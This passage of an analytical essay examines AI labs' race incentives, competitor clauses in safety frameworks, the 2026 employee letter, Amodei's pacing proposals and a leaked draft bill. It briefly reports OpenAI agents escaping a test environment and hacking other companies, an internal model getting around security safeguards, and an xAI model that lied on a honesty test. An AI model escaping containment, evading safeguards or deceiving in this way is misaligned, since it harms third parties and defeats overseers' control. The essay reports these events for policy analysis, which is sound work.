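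In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a convincing warning may lead a rival to invest sooner, because verified evidence of a dangerous ability also indicates how far the sender's research has got. If the sender's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk, because the sender warns only when it expects the warning to lower that risk. A subsidy for warnings can change this by leading a lab to issue warnings that speed up the race more than they help defenders. Praise from the press might have the same effect.

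An actual accident is harder to dismiss as manipulation, but it need not stop a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster changes little unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain, and that it can speed up a lab that thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose a lab believes it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins and that its rival has a 15% chance. If the lab counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, winning instead of its rival reduces its expected loss by 10. If an accident convinces the lab that the loss would be 200, winning reduces its expected loss by 20, so it has more reason to race. Both labs can reason this way if each believes it is the safer one, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

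The events of 2026 only partly support this. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, so it affected more than the tone of the debate. But by December it had not led to a rule on how fast the leading labs could go.

### Clauses that follow a competitor down

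Some safety frameworks contain the reverse of a conditional promise to stop: they let a company relax its safeguards if a rival behaves badly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the best-known clause. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first do four things:

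- Rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- Judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Announce the change publicly.
- Keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. If anyone can get dangerous help from an unprotected model, blocking the same help on an equally capable model prevents little harm and drives away legitimate users. The clause could also deter a rival that cares about the overall danger from weakening its safeguards, because the rival knows that the developer that made the promise may then do the same.

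The weak point is the last condition. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 45% and still be more protective. A third lab with the same clause could then cite either of them. Each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer and truthfully say that it was not the worst. The requirement that overall risk should not rise is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met, and weaker filters could still add risk because not all attackers know which model is weakest.

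Other companies have written similar clauses. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without adequate protection. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. This clause was better than one that only requires an announcement, because it committed the company to seek regulation that could remove its reason for lowering its safeguards.

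OpenAI can rewrite its clause like any other part of its framework, so readers should compare the current version with the four conditions above. A version that didn't require a public announcement would be much weaker, because outsiders couldn't tell when OpenAI was using it.

Companies have also eased their rules without relying on a competitor clause, by interpreting the rules generously. Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks such changes, gives two examples. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cyberattacks. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's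 standard, but said that the wording was ambiguous.

### The staff letter and the September call

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. They acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", the situation shown in the race table.

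Signing the employees' open letter would have been brave if their employers had objected, but Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also published its own statement that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A careless lab gives up almost nothing by making a promise with no date or threshold.

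The letter may still have been useful. Two careful labs that each wrongly believe the other would never stop will race, and a public statement by 1,200 of their employees gives both a reason to reconsider. But the letter is weak evidence about any one company. Even a lab that intends to race gains if its rival holds back, so it too would want to encourage the idea that both might stop.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. These were embedded evaluators at every leading lab, limits on the pace of AI progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators whatever others did, and let METR in the next month. The other two steps depended on rivals and governments. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government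 support, so outsiders should not treat the lack of a private pact between the labs as a sign of bad faith.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman and Elon Musk were among the executives who responded favourably. If 95% of careful labs and 90% of careless ones would endorse a slowdown that nobody could yet enforce, an outsider who thought a lab 40% likely to be careful should raise that estimate to about 41% after it endorses one.

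Anthropic's lead weakens the evidence further. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown that keeps competitors in the same order benefits the leader. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but did not want the industry to police itself.

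In June, the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed a test for promises that depend on what rivals do (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for research on more advanced AI, while everyone else gets access to it. Howard does not want AI to slow down, but he argued that a leading lab that claims to want a slowdown could produce one by itself, and that Anthropic had chosen to do the opposite. His test is too strict, because a rival close behind would soon take the lead and could decline to follow the rule.

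### The draft bill

In October Politico obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare a public call with a private one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws and let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

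Amodei had cited the hacking of Hugging Face as one of two reasons to slow down, but he said it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. It would not by itself have reached the bill's threshold. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

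Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company's draft need not contain everything it wants, but thought offering this one as late as September was a very bad sign.

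Cimino's explanation is plausible, because Anthropic had been promoting the underlying proposals since June. But the confidential draft is better evidence of what Anthropic will settle for than a public essay, because Anthropic did not expect the draft to improve its reputation.

### The November proposals and the charge of capture

On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

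*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Some safety rules do have this effect. A $20 million audit would take about 0.03% of the revenue of a company earning $67 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

Whether the charge is fair depends on whom each rule burdens. It fits the October draft fairly well, because a high threshold for government action and limits on state laws would both have reduced the burden on Anthropic. It fits the waiting period badly if the law applies it only to models that advance the frontier, since the leader would then wait most often and its rivals could catch up. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei also now wants any federal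 law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further. That gives up one of the advantages in the October draft, although only after the public criticism. Even if Sacks is wrong about the motive, he could still be right that Congress should not let one company write the law.

### What Anthropic did before any law existed

Amodei also announced limits that Anthropic had already accepted. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the main ones. Besides pausing general releases, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of its work on new capabilities. It will also wait 14 days after training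 any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve future ones.

The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competitive and investor pressure. A careful lab in the race table would accept a little restraint alone and a lot jointly, but so might a careless lab that wanted credit for giving up little. If a lab trains such a model every four months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of this research for about 12% of the time, compared with 50 to 75% under the proposed law. Its researchers can use the previous model in the meantime.

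The six-week delay seems a bigger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no security incident had caused it, which makes it better evidence than OpenAI's decision in September to delay training its most powerful models. OpenAI did that after an internal model got around its security safeguards, and even a careless lab might stop to fix such a fault. However, postponing a training run can free chips to serve customers, and Anthropic has been short of chips before.

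Investors do not seem to have regarded the package as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026, in *AI*), citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may have thought that care now would prevent a worse setback later. But if restraint raises a company's value, a careless lab has a reason to copy it.

### Acts that would separate the sincere callers

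Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that calling for a slower pace is easy, but defending any particular mechanism is hard because the available ones have flaws. A lab that did not want the slowdown it called for would have more to lose from the acts below than a lab that did.

| Act | Why a careless lab would avoid it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the bill text it gives to Congress | The text would expose any gap between its essays and its requests | Anthropic's draft became public through a leak |
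| Backing a rule that costs it more than its rivals | It would lose its lead | Amodei has proposed a wait, but Anthropic has not published bill text for it |
| Lobbying against weaker rules that would suit it | It would pay to lose an advantage | Amodei wants states to be free to go further |
| Accepting the proposed limit before the law requires it | It would lose research time for nothing | Anthropic waits 14 days instead of 60 to 90 |
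| Letting outsiders check that it is keeping the limit | They might find that it is cheating | Both Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded evaluators, with narrower terms at OpenAI |
| Keeping the limit when rivals don't follow | It would lose sales and position every month | Anthropic's delay has lasted only a few weeks |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have endorsed a slower pace, but outsiders can learn little from this until they do something on this list. Anthropic has done more, though most of it required only modest sacrifices. Amodei said the company would extend the training delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by January. An extension while competitors kept training would be much better evidence of commitment than the original six-week delay, especially if METR could confirm that the work was unfinished. Starting on time would be weak evidence either way, because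 the work might be finished.
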